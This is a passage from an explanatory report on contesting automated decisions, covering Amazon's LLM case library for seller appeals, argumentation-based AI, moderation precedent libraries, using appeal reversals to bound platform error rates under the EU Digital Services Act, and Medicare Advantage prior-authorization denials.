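In the example of the 100 invoices, a request of this kind would mean the model didn't have to make an impossible guess. But the system counts a check as verified when the file contains evidence that supports it, without phoning anyone to confirm, so a good enough forgery could still pass.

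The language model, Claude Sonnet 4, keeps the same weights. Everything the system learns from past appeals is stored in the case library, so this is a change to stored examples, the second of the seven repairs listed at the start. Du and colleagues do not report adding new appeals to the library after the launch, so their results show what a case library can do, but not whether it improves as more appeals arrive.

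### Seventeen, 21 and 23 correct answers

In the offline test, the plain language model agreed with the second reviewer on 70.8% of appeals. Adding actions and information requests raised this to 87.5%, and adding the graph of past cases raised it to 95.8%. After the launch in January 2026, the full system reached 96.3% on 136 live appeals.

The offline test was very small. The appendix describes 27 test cases, but no whole number of correct answers out of 27 gives any of the three reported percentages. They do fit 24 cases, with 17, 21 and 23 correct answers. If there were 24 cases, adding the case library led to two more correct answers. The 95% confidence interval would be about 80% to 99% for the full system and about 69% to 96% for the version without the library.

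Two other results are consistent with a total of 27 cases. Giving the language model similar past cases as plain text produced 63.0% agreement, and copying the majority outcome of similar cases produced 37.0%. Du and colleagues conclude that unstructured past cases confuse the model, because it reached 70.8% without them. But 17 correct answers out of 24 is 70.8%, and 17 out of 27 is 63.0%, so the apparent harm may come entirely from three extra cases in the total.

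The plain model also had a harder task because it had to answer yes or no, while the versions that could ask for information got credit for a request if the second reviewer had relied on a check that the file could not support. Rewarding caution is sensible, but it explains some of the rise from 70.8% to 87.5%. Since 19 of the 27 appeals ended in a reversal, a program that approved every appeal would have scored about 70%. A newer language model might beat that score without help, but it still couldn't know whether a supplier would confirm an invoice.

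The live figures are stronger evidence. The paper also gives the agreement rate as 97.1%, or 132 of 136 appeals, which differs from its other figure by one appeal. According to its breakdown by type of decision, the system asked for more information in three of the remaining four appeals, and the second reviewer rejected them. In the fourth, the system recommended rejection and the reviewer reinstated the seller.

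Du and colleagues attribute the disagreements to checks that reviewers made with internal tools, such as a physical search of inventory bins, and say the system was right to ask for more information. That explanation fits the three requests for information but not the fourth appeal, in which the reviewer reinstated a seller whom the system would have kept blocked. All 47 of the system's approvals matched the reviewers' decisions, but with so few approvals the true error rate could still be as high as 6%.

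### Agreeing with a reviewer who may be wrong

All these percentages measure agreement with the second reviewer, who can be wrong, as the lending example showed. If second reviewers regularly accept forged confirmations from one supplier, the library will store those confirmations as good evidence, and the system will score perfectly by repeating the error.

The right answer in the expired-food appeal is unclear. The customer did receive expired food. The first decision applied a zero-tolerance policy, while the later ones weighed one bad delivery against thousands of good ones. Both approaches are defensible, and the choice between them is a matter of policy. Amazon could check its approvals by seeing whether reinstated sellers attract new complaints, but it can't check its rejections this way because blocked sellers make no sales.

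It is also uncertain how often new checks cause reversals. Reversed appeals involved an average of 4.9 checks, against 2.0 for the others. This is consistent with new checks being the main cause, but reviewers who are already inclined to reverse a decision may also investigate further, or document more to justify themselves. Du and colleagues distinguish reversals due to missing checks from those due to different readings of the same evidence, but do not count how many there were of each.

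The system helps with the second review, but first reviewers may keep making the same rejections. If second reviewers keep overturning those rejections after calls to suppliers, Amazon could have first reviewers make the calls, or ask every seller for the supplier's confirmation at the start. Either option would change a written rule and spare some sellers a second review. Du and colleagues plan something similar. They report that first reviewers work from several overlapping sets of procedures, and they hope to derive clearer ones from the second reviewers' corrections.

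### Decisions that rest on arguments

Another way to learn from reasons is to build the decision out of arguments that people can add to or defeat. This is the aim of computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents claims together with the arguments for and against them. The position paper *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave can challenge that rule, and the bank can add an exception. The exception then applies to everyone in her position, without any retraining.

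In many such systems, each argument has a strength between 0 and 1. Under one common method, two arguments on the same side with strengths a and b combine to a strength of 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). A claim that starts at strength v rises to v + (1 − v)d if the supporting side is stronger by d, and falls to v − v·d if the opposing side is stronger by d.

The expired-food appeal might work like this, with invented numbers. The claim "reinstate the seller" starts at 0.5. The complaint opposes it with a strength of 0.6, which lowers the claim to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The seller then adds her stock-rotation records, with a strength of 0.5, and the warehouse inspection, with a strength of 0.6. Their combined strength is 0.8, which exceeds the complaint's by 0.2, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Then somebody proves that the inspection covered a different warehouse, which defeats the inspection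 argument and leaves only the records. The complaint is now stronger by 0.1, so the claim drops to 0.45, just below the halfway mark.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) treats an appeal as a dialogue in which the two sides take turns. For example, an institution refuses a youth loan because the applicant is over 18. She replies that unemployed people under 25 also qualify. The institution points to her identity card, which shows she is 26. The side that runs out of answers loses the appeal. The paper also sorts arguments by kind, which could help an operator learn from them. A complaint that someone in the same circumstances got a loan, for instance, suggests that staff or software are applying a rule unevenly.

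An argument added to one appeal changes only that appeal, unless later cases share the argument. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* stores general arguments for each possible decision, with conditions for when each applies. The researchers tested this on 360 invented patients, with nine possible treatments for a brain tumour. After the system ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly for one patient, they adjusted the strengths of some arguments and clarified two definitions. Across all the patients, the share of recommendations that matched the reference answers rose from 80% to 88%.

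The test shows how far one change can spread, and a bad correction would spread just as far. The researchers chose the patient and made the corrections themselves, so an ordinary challenger might not achieve the same result. Without corrections, different versions of the system matched between 44% and 88% of the reference answers, probably because a flaw in the shared arguments affects every patient they apply to.

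Software can also work out which changes would produce a desired result. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) calculate how sensitive a conclusion is to the weight of each link between arguments, then adjust the weights step by step until the conclusion reaches a chosen strength. The method worked well on artificial examples. Someone who wanted a bad decision could use it equally well, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the new weights make sense.

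Argumentation is much further from everyday use than Amazon's library. Leofante and colleagues wrote that complete systems would need considerable engineering, and the later tests used synthetic data. People also have to write the arguments or have a model extract them, though *Learning and Contesting Assumption-based Argumentation Frameworks* (De Angelis, 2025) describes a method that learns them from examples.

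### A library of moderation precedents

In November 2026, researchers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, published a case library for content moderation in *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). A specially trained model reduces each post to its topic, its main claim and a few telling quotations. Software then finds the 16 most similar past cases. The new post gets the most common label, such as "safe" or "high-risk", among the cases that are similar enough. If none are, a person decides.

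When the company changes its policy, moderators relabel the affected cases without changing the model. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which got new labels under a revised policy. The system's average recall, the share of posts with a given label that it correctly identified, fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. For a model trained on the posts in the usual way, it fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. The comparison favours the library, because moderators updated its labels and the paper does not mention retraining the other model on the revised ones. Still, relabelling cases is probably quicker than retraining.

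New cases wait in a separate store until moderators have audited a sample from the batch. The batch enters the library only if at least 95% of the sampled labels are correct under the current policy. The company also sets a similarity threshold for each case. A post whose hostility is only implied gets a high threshold, so it affects decisions only about posts that closely match it.

The audit's effectiveness depends on the size of the sample, which the paper does not give for cases from live moderation. If 10% of a batch's labels are wrong, the batch has about a 6% chance of passing when moderators check 100 cases, but a 39% chance when they check 20. A library of 40,000 cases with 5% of its labels wrong would contain 2,000 bad precedents.

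In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three AI agents that store past tasks and copy from similar ones. One agent, which answered questions about health records, got 17% right with a fixed memory of 100 records, 13% when it stored everything it did, and 39% when it stored only answers that matched the known correct ones. The agents tended to repeat the mistakes in similar records and then store the repeats. Using a language model to choose which records to store helped with the health questions, but a driving agent did worse this way than with a fixed memory. An appeals system that added its own recommendations to its library could get worse in the same way, so a person should confirm each case first.

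### Looking after the cases

The main advantage of a case library over retraining is that staff can find and remove a bad lesson. Xiaohongshu makes the final decision by counting votes. If the company logs them, it can list every past decision whose outcome depended on a faulty case, and reopen those decisions. Amazon can trace the effects of a bad lesson less precisely from its records, because a language model makes the final overall assessment, within limits set by the checks.

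Changes to a library also have more local effects than retraining, because a new precedent affects only cases that the system rates as similar. If the measure of similarity is poor, though, a precedent about expired food could influence an appeal over damaged toys.

Larger libraries work better if the added cases are varied. When Lu and colleagues increased theirs from 1,000 to 40,000 cases, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 64.0 to 83.8, but it fell to 69.5 when three-quarters of the cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates. Appeals would produce many near-duplicates. If Meta had stored all 210 reversals of the police cartoon as separate cases, they could have filled all 16 votes on any similar drawing.

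The system also performs worse when some labels have far more cases than others. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the measure fell to 69.3, and the system correctly identified only 51% of the posts under the label it handled worst. A library built from appeals could easily become as uneven as the invented lender's reversals.

Precedents can also conflict. One reviewer may accept an unclear match in a supplier register, while another rejects it. If nine stored cases follow the first reviewer and seven the second, a majority vote follows the nine, even if the seven are more recent and better reasoned. Argumentation makes the disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide which argument is stronger. An operator could have a senior reviewer settle such conflicts and mark the losing cases as overruled.

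Old cases become misleading when policies change. In the expired-food appeal, the system found nine similar precedents, all of them approvals. If Amazon returned to strict zero tolerance, all nine would support the wrong decision until somebody relabelled or removed them. Xiaohongshu's moderators look for such cases using keywords and similarity to a few example posts, and they record each change. Xiong and colleagues also delete records that are rarely used or have led to poor results. For appeals, deleting records that led to poor results is safer than deleting rarely used ones, since a precedent may be rarely used only because few people in that situation appeal.

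## Appeals as a minimum count of moderation errors

Amazon's case library uses past reversals to guide later decisions. A platform can also use reversals to check whether it makes more mistakes than it promised. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a paper by three Meta employees, explains this check and treats successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. Appeals can't reliably estimate all errors, as the lending example showed, but the minimum is valid even if people who appeal differ from those who don't. The paper is theoretical and reports no results, although Meta holds the records needed for the check.

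### Two counts and an error budget

Suppose a platform's software removes D posts and the platform later reverses R of those removals on appeal. F is the number of removals that were wrong under the platform's own policy. Nobody knows F, because many users with a good case never appeal. The platform has declared an error budget, b, the largest share of removals it allows to be wrong. A platform that promises 97% precision (the share of its removals that are correct) has a budget of 3%.

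If every reversal admits a real mistake, the R reversed removals are all among the F wrongful ones, so F is at least R. But some reversals are themselves mistakes or favours. If ε is the share of reversals that are not true admissions of error, then:

F ≥ (1 − ε)R

Dividing by D turns this into a minimum error rate. The platform has missed its target if:

(1 − ε)R / D > b

In the paper's example, a platform makes one million removals, reverses 47,000 and has an error budget of 3%, which allows 30,000 mistakes. If all the reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. If a fifth of the reversals were themselves mistaken, at least 37,600 removals were wrong, or 3.76%, which is still over budget. The finding that the platform is over budget holds unless at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, were mistaken. In general, this break-even value of ε is 1 − bD/R, where b is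 the error budget, D the number of decisions and R the number of reversals. Agarwal and colleagues suggest publishing it with any finding, so that readers can judge whether that many reversals could be mistaken.

The example is invented, but its proportions are realistic. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide between October and December 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million (4.8%) after further review. That figure alone doesn't show that TikTok missed a target, because some reinstatements may not have followed an appeal and the calculation also needs a budget.

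### Few appeals and early counts

Suppose only a tenth of the users who had posts wrongly removed file an appeal, and most of those who do are English speakers with large followings. The reversals will be few and unrepresentative, but each genuine one still counts as one wrongful removal. Appeals from the other users could raise the minimum but not lower it.

For the same reason, the platform doesn't have to wait for late appeals. If the final total will be 47,000 reversals, the count will pass 30,000 when about 64% of them have arrived. If the total will be 150,000, the count will pass 30,000 when 20% have arrived. The platform can check the count every day without increasing the risk of a false alarm, because it is counting events rather than drawing samples.

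A system can pass the test and still make many errors. If the invented lender had a budget of 3%, its refusals in group A would fail the test, with 6.4 reversals per 100 refusals, and those in group B would pass, with 0.8, even though 20% of the refusals in each group were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the test cannot show whether a system is fair, and that it gives less protection to groups that appeal less.

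If users are allowed to appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can never exceed a budget of 3%, so the test cannot detect a problem however bad the moderation is. Agarwal and colleagues would call this result "uninformative" and keep "no finding" for cases where the test had a real chance of detecting a problem. They want platforms to declare the line between the two before anyone looks at the data. A platform could still pass by granting fewer appeals, which lowers R without correcting any wrongful removals.

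### When the minimum is wrong

Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched reversals and removals the most likely cause of a false finding. A platform might divide July's reversals by July's removals, although many of those reversals concern posts removed in May. If removals have fallen since May, the error rate will look too high. A log of restored posts may also mix restorations from appeals with bulk restorations, such as those made after engineers withdraw a faulty classifier. The platform therefore needs to trace each reversal to one removal in D and count it once. It should also run the test separately for each policy area, language and version of the model.

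The second reviewer must also have the same evidence and apply the same standard as the software did. If a user wins by supplying a new document, as many of Amazon's sellers did, the reversal doesn't show that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. A platform that restores posts whenever its reviewers are in doubt, or that relaxes its nudity policy between the removal and the appeal, will reverse some removals that were correct when it made them.

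Even with the same evidence and standard, reviewers make mistakes. Wrongly rejecting an appeal only lowers the minimum, but wrongly granting one can make it too high. Agarwal and colleagues consider the 36.2% margin reassuring because a platform would have to be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it grants. But the invented lender's reviewers were wrong about more than that share of the appeals they granted, even though they judged most appeals correctly, and a platform's reviewers could be too. Suppose users appeal 30,000 wrongful removals and 170,000 correct ones. If reviewers reverse all of the first group and 10% of the second, they make 30,000 + 17,000 = 47,000 reversals, of which 36.2% are mistaken.

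A platform can measure ε by having separate auditors decide a random sample of granted appeals again, under the original policy and without knowing the first outcome. This won't reveal errors that everyone shares. For example, if the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread the policy on satire in the same way, they will all approve the same wrongful removals.

Finally, the platform must set the budget in advance and intend it as a limit for the removals in question. If 3% is a long-run average or a goal, 4.7% in one quarter doesn't break a commitment.

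### Estimating the errors that nobody appealed

Agarwal and colleagues contrast their method with a proposal by the legal scholar Sebastian Schwemer, whose 2024 article they consider the closest earlier work. Schwemer also saw that complaints understate errors, and suggested estimating the share of errors that users do not appeal. If half of all wrongful removals end in a reversal, 47,000 genuine reversals imply 94,000 wrongful removals. If only a quarter do, they imply 188,000. The platform can't learn from its appeals what share of wrongful removals end in a reversal, so it can't tell which estimate is right, but the minimum is 47,000 in both cases.

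But Schwemer's proposal addresses a regulator's main question, how many mistakes the platform makes in total. It also helps when the test finds no breach. A platform with 10,000 genuine reversals per million removals passes the test if its error budget is 3%, but it has still exceeded that budget if fewer than a third of its wrongful removals end in a reversal. To find out, the platform would have to check a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed.

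### Why an audit makes a poor yardstick

Agarwal and colleagues first built an alarm that compares reversals with audit results, then proved that it does not test the quality of moderation. The audits check random samples of removals, which many platforms already do. An audit gives a range for the number of wrongful removals, and the alarm goes off if reversals exceed the upper limit.

Suppose 20,000 of a platform's million removals are wrong, and an audit of 10,000 removals puts the upper limit on wrongful removals at about 22,700. Genuine reversals cannot exceed 20,000, so they stay below the limit and raise no alarm. If the software then gets worse and wrongly removes 80,000 posts, the upper limit from the next audit rises to about 85,300. There is still no alarm, because genuine reversals cannot exceed 80,000.

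The alarm can go off only if the audit's upper limit is below the true number of wrongful removals or if the reversal count is wrong. If the count is correct and the method for setting the upper limit makes it too low at most 2.5% of the time, the alarm will go off at most 2.5% of the time, no matter how good or bad the moderation is. An alarm may still reveal a real fault in the measurement, such as an audit that left out a whole category of posts. The original test avoids this problem because its budget is fixed in advance and doesn't rise when moderation gets worse.

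### Posts that the software missed

Appeals against removals say nothing about harmful posts that stayed up. For those, Agarwal and colleagues use reports from other users. If the platform leaves a post up and later removes it after a report, on the same evidence and under the same policy, it has admitted a miss. With T correct removals and C admitted misses, recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed) can be at most:

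T / (T + C)

The platform should discount C for mistaken corrections, just as it discounts R. If a million removals were all correct and users' reports led to another 140,000 correct removals, recall was at most 87.7%. A platform that had promised 95% recall would have missed its target, however few people report posts.

This version is easier to get wrong, because T must include every correct removal of that kind of content by any of the platform's systems. If another system had correctly removed two million more posts, the limit would be 3,000,000/3,140,000, or 95.5%, which would no longer support the finding.

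### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives people in the European Union a right to challenge moderation decisions and requires platforms to publish the results. Under Article 20 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after telling a user about a decision. They must provide a complaint system that is easy to use, handle complaints promptly and without discrimination, and reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. People can also complain when a platform refuses to act on content they reported.

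A platform's complaint system may not meet these standards. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's process for challenging moderation decisions did not comply with the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom help run this system, describe it in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Platforms pay for the proceedings, which are generally free for users. The platforms must engage in good faith, but the decisions do not bind them. User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, found that TikTok handled content as the body recommended nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms.

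Under Article 23, platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of platforms' reports, very large platforms imposed 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, including 1.52 million by YouTube. Some of those users may later have had a valid complaint. Excluding such complaints lowers R, so the minimum is weaker but still true.

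The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the reporting rules and gives all platforms the same template. The largest ones report every six months. They must state how many complaints they received, how many decisions they upheld or reversed, how long they took to do so, and what happened in outside disputes. They must also give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems and explain how they calculated these figures.

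### Forty-five million complaints in six months

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Platforms' first reports on the common template, published in February 2026, contain more recent figures, and settlement bodies publish their own.

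| Type of challenge | Period | Decisions | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints with a disclosed outcome | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Disputes before all settlement bodies | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 | 88.4% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59.0% |

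The first two rows come from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* and the others from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The settlement bodies' very high rates are misleading. In 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform did not send Appeals Centre Europe the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. These rulings are not evidence that the platform's decisions were wrong. Where the centre could review removed content, it disagreed with the platform 52% of the time.

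Those disagreements concern removals the platform had left in place, so they suggest R misses real errors. They do not help measure ε, which concerns appeals the platform granted. They are also a tiny and unrepresentative sample, with about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints decided.

Reversal rates for internal complaints vary from 9.6% at YouTube to 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. These rates don't show which service makes the most mistakes, because a platform with few mistakes could have a high reversal rate if only people with strong cases complain. The test divides reversals by all removals instead of by complaints.

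### What outsiders still cannot calculate

TikTok's public data almost allow the test. In the second half of 2025, TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints and reversed about 7.1 million decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists 258.7 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. Reversals equal about 2.8% of those actions. TikTok also reported a precision of 97.6%, which implies that 2.4% of its automated removals were wrong. The reversals seem to exceed the errors that TikTok says it made.

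This finding is invalid because the numbers cover different decisions. The complaints include some from people whose reports TikTok had rejected, and some about decisions made by staff. Reversals in July may concern removals in spring. The excess disappears if even 13% of the reversals do not belong in the comparison. The number of actions is also uncertain. Platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, which holds 169.2 million records from TikTok for the same kind of action in the same six months. With that number, the reversals would equal 4.2% of actions.

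Other platforms' figures differ even more. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions on user content, but the database has 170,000. X reported 20.87 million and sent no matching records. Trujillo and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies between the two sources for all eight platforms they examined.

The Act also leaves open what "accuracy" means. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the share of correct decisions is a poor measure when one kind of case is much more common than the other. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for its moderation of user content alongside a recall of 0.15%. Both figures can be true if nearly all posts are harmless, because a system that removes very few posts will still be right about nearly all of them. A platform could even define accuracy as the share of removals that it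 did not reverse, and reversals could then never contradict the figure because it would be calculated from them.

To run the test, outsiders would need to know the number of removals in a defined group, how many of them users could appeal, and how many of those same removals the platform reversed. The template does not provide these figures. It divides complaints by type of decision, such as a removal or an account suspension, but not by policy area, and it does not link reversals to the period of the original decisions. Outsiders would also need to know how many reversals relied on new evidence or a different standard.

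Above all, they would need an error budget. The Act requires platforms to report how accurate their systems were, but not to commit to a future level of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to publish such a target for each group of removals, with the date they set it. They acknowledge that a platform could choose a target too lax to miss, so they would require the published target to be the one the platform uses internally and make the platform explain any change.

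## Health insurance denials that few patients appeal

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per person to provide the same coverage. For many expensive treatments, the doctor must ask the insurer for approval before the patient gets care, a process called prior authorization. The insurer checks whether the care is medically necessary and meets Medicare's rules. Because its payment is fixed, the insurer has a reason to look for waste but also to deny care that patients need.

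A patient or her doctor can appeal a denial to the insurer. The insurer has 30 days to decide a standard appeal and 72 hours to decide an urgent one, according to Wood's *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year*. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Most denials never reach that reviewer because nobody appeals them.

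### What is known about the algorithms

Insurers use software, including AI, to process requests, but federal rules don't make them publish how many denials began with a model's recommendation. A bill before Congress would require this.

The best-known dispute concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that decides requests for care after a hospital stay for UnitedHealth and other insurers. In a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let naviHealth's prediction tool override doctors' judgement, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. No court has found these allegations to be true. UnitedHealth replies that the tool only advises the people who make coverage decisions, and the company has tried to limit what it must disclose about the algorithm, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. Even if the 90% figure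 is correct, it covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it is not the tool's error rate.

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 on admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers' own staff and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth also denied requests more often than others for inpatient rehabilitation (68%) and long-term hospital care (73%). These figures can't show whether naviHealth's software caused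 the higher denial rates, because its patients may have been different or its staff may have applied stricter rules.

In January 2026, the government began its own trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states. Private vendors use AI to check requests for certain services, and a licensed clinician must make the final decision. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, use of one common spinal injection fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%, compared with other states. The researchers could not yet tell whether the reductions were in wasteful or necessary care. Their comparison also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of requiring approval at all.

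TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes government records from the trial's first three months. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the trial, had asked at least four of the six vendors for information or a plan to correct problems, including delays and technical failures.

### Between 9.3% and 97.8%

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation, of data that insurers send to CMS.

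Patients appealed about 470,000 denials, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of them, or 9.3% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807). Nobody appealed about 3.6 million denials, or 88.5%. If patients had appealed all of these and lost every time, the share reversed would still be 9.3%. If they had won every time, it would be 97.8% (9.3% + 88.5%). The remaining 2.2% are the appeals that patients actually lost.

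The same calculation works for individual types of care. The lower three rows use the inspector general's figures for June 2024, as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of all denials reversed if everyone had appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
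| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The width of each range equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a high success rate of appeals does not make it narrower. Insurers reversed nearly every appealed denial of nursing care, yet the range for nursing care is wider than the one for long-term hospitals, where most appeals failed.

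A low appeal rate may or may not be a problem. Some patients may not appeal because their doctor agrees that a cheaper scan will do, while others might have won but did not know they could appeal. The high reversal rate is also ambiguous, because doctors may appeal only their strongest cases, and an appeal often supplies a document that was missing from the request. KFF adds that insurers may reverse a denial to keep the case from the independent reviewer, since losing there lowers the plan's star rating, a public measure of quality.

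The share of denials that were wrong could therefore fall outside this range. It could be lower than 9.3%, because that figure may include many reversals based on new evidence, which don't necessarily show that the original denial was wrong. It could also be higher than 97.8%, because insurers may have wrongly rejected some of the appeals that patients lost.

### What a random sample found

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), HHS OIG had coding experts and doctors review a random sample of 250 prior-authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. It estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

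Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these wrongful denials within three months. Every patient in the sample who appealed a wrongful denial won, so nobody had appealed the denials that still stood.

In 2019, insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials, which is about six times the error rate across all denials. KFF's figures for that year also imply that insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials, whereas the inspector general estimated that 2.8% of denials were both wrongful and reversed. More than half of the reversals may therefore have concerned requests that did not meet the rules when the insurer first decided. However, the two figures cover different insurers and periods, and the 2.8% could be as high as 5.7%.

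The review also found errors that insurers could fix. One insurer denied a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the insurer's rule would have denied a walker to every patient in the same position. Another insurer asked for records already in the file.

In a parallel sample of payment denials, an insurer discovered a programming error only because the inspector general had asked for a randomly chosen case. The same error may have affected 163 other payment requests, and the case led the insurer to other providers whom the error had probably harmed.

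The 13.3% figure may be out of date. Since 2024, a federal rule has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from applying stricter criteria than traditional Medicare does, which should have removed some of these errors. A new random sample would show whether it has.

### Seven steps from a denial to a reversal

An audit can show how many wrongful denials go unappealed, but not why. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. A person first recognises that something has harmed her, then holds somebody responsible, and then asks that party for a remedy. A patient who goes home after a hip operation may never learn that her surgeon requested a nursing facility and the insurer refused, so she doesn't reach the naming stage. If she knows about the denial but thinks the surgeon filled in the form badly,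 she blames the wrong party and doesn't appeal to the insurer.

Research on administrative burden explains why patients who blame their insurer for a denial may still not appeal. Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, distinguish the burden of learning about a procedure, the burden of complying with it, and psychological burdens such as stress and stigma. All three are likely to be heavier for someone who is seriously ill.

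Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine being flagged by the Amsterdam holiday-rental system from the designers' workshops. The participants wanted to discuss the decision with officials and outside advisers, to get support from the city and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible. The city had not put the system into use, so the interviews show what people expect to need but not what stops them from contesting a real decision.

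Institutions can also make their decisions hard to challenge. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes how Idaho called the formula behind its disability-care budgets a trade secret. People whose budgets were cut could not examine the calculation, so they argued that the state had given them no fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula, but the state had still not fully introduced the replacement when the paper appeared in 2026.

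Barrier monitoring, which the contestability score discussed earlier leaves out, would follow denied patients through seven steps.

| Step | What to measure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | Full and partial denials, and withdrawn requests | Have doctors review a random sample |
| Notified | Share of patients who got the reason and their appeal rights in a language they read | Telephone a random sample of denied patients |
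| Aware of the right | Share who know that they can appeal, and by when | Survey people who did not appeal |
| Able to file | Share of attempts that end in a complete appeal, and the hours they take | Send mystery applicants through the process |
| Filed | Appeals divided by denials, for each service, contractor and group of patients | Send different notices at random |
| Heard | Share of appeals decided on their merits, and in time to help | Follow a random sample, including dismissed appeals |
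| Reversed | Reversals divided by decided appeals, and whether the patient then got the care | Have second reviewers decide a sample blind, and check treatment records |

Each row shows something that an appeal rate does not. KFF's count of denials excludes withdrawn requests, so it would not include a patient whose doctor gave up partway through the request. For the second step, CMS's *Prior Authorization API* explains that an insurer must give a specific reason when it denies a request. The insurer sends this reply to the provider who made the request, and the patient may not see it.

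Timing matters most for patients waiting in hospital. KFF reports that initial denials delayed rehabilitation and long-term hospital care by an average of five to six days. The deadline for deciding a standard appeal is thirty days, and a decision that late would not help most of these patients.

Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 requests and receive 115 appeals, an appeal rate of 11.5%. At the first, 900 patients get the notice, 500 understand that they can appeal, and 200 could manage the paperwork. At the second, 900 get the notice, 850 understand that they can appeal, and 200 could manage the paperwork. The first should begin by rewriting its notice, while the second needs to simplify the form or offer help with it.

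### Mystery applicants, surveys and random notices

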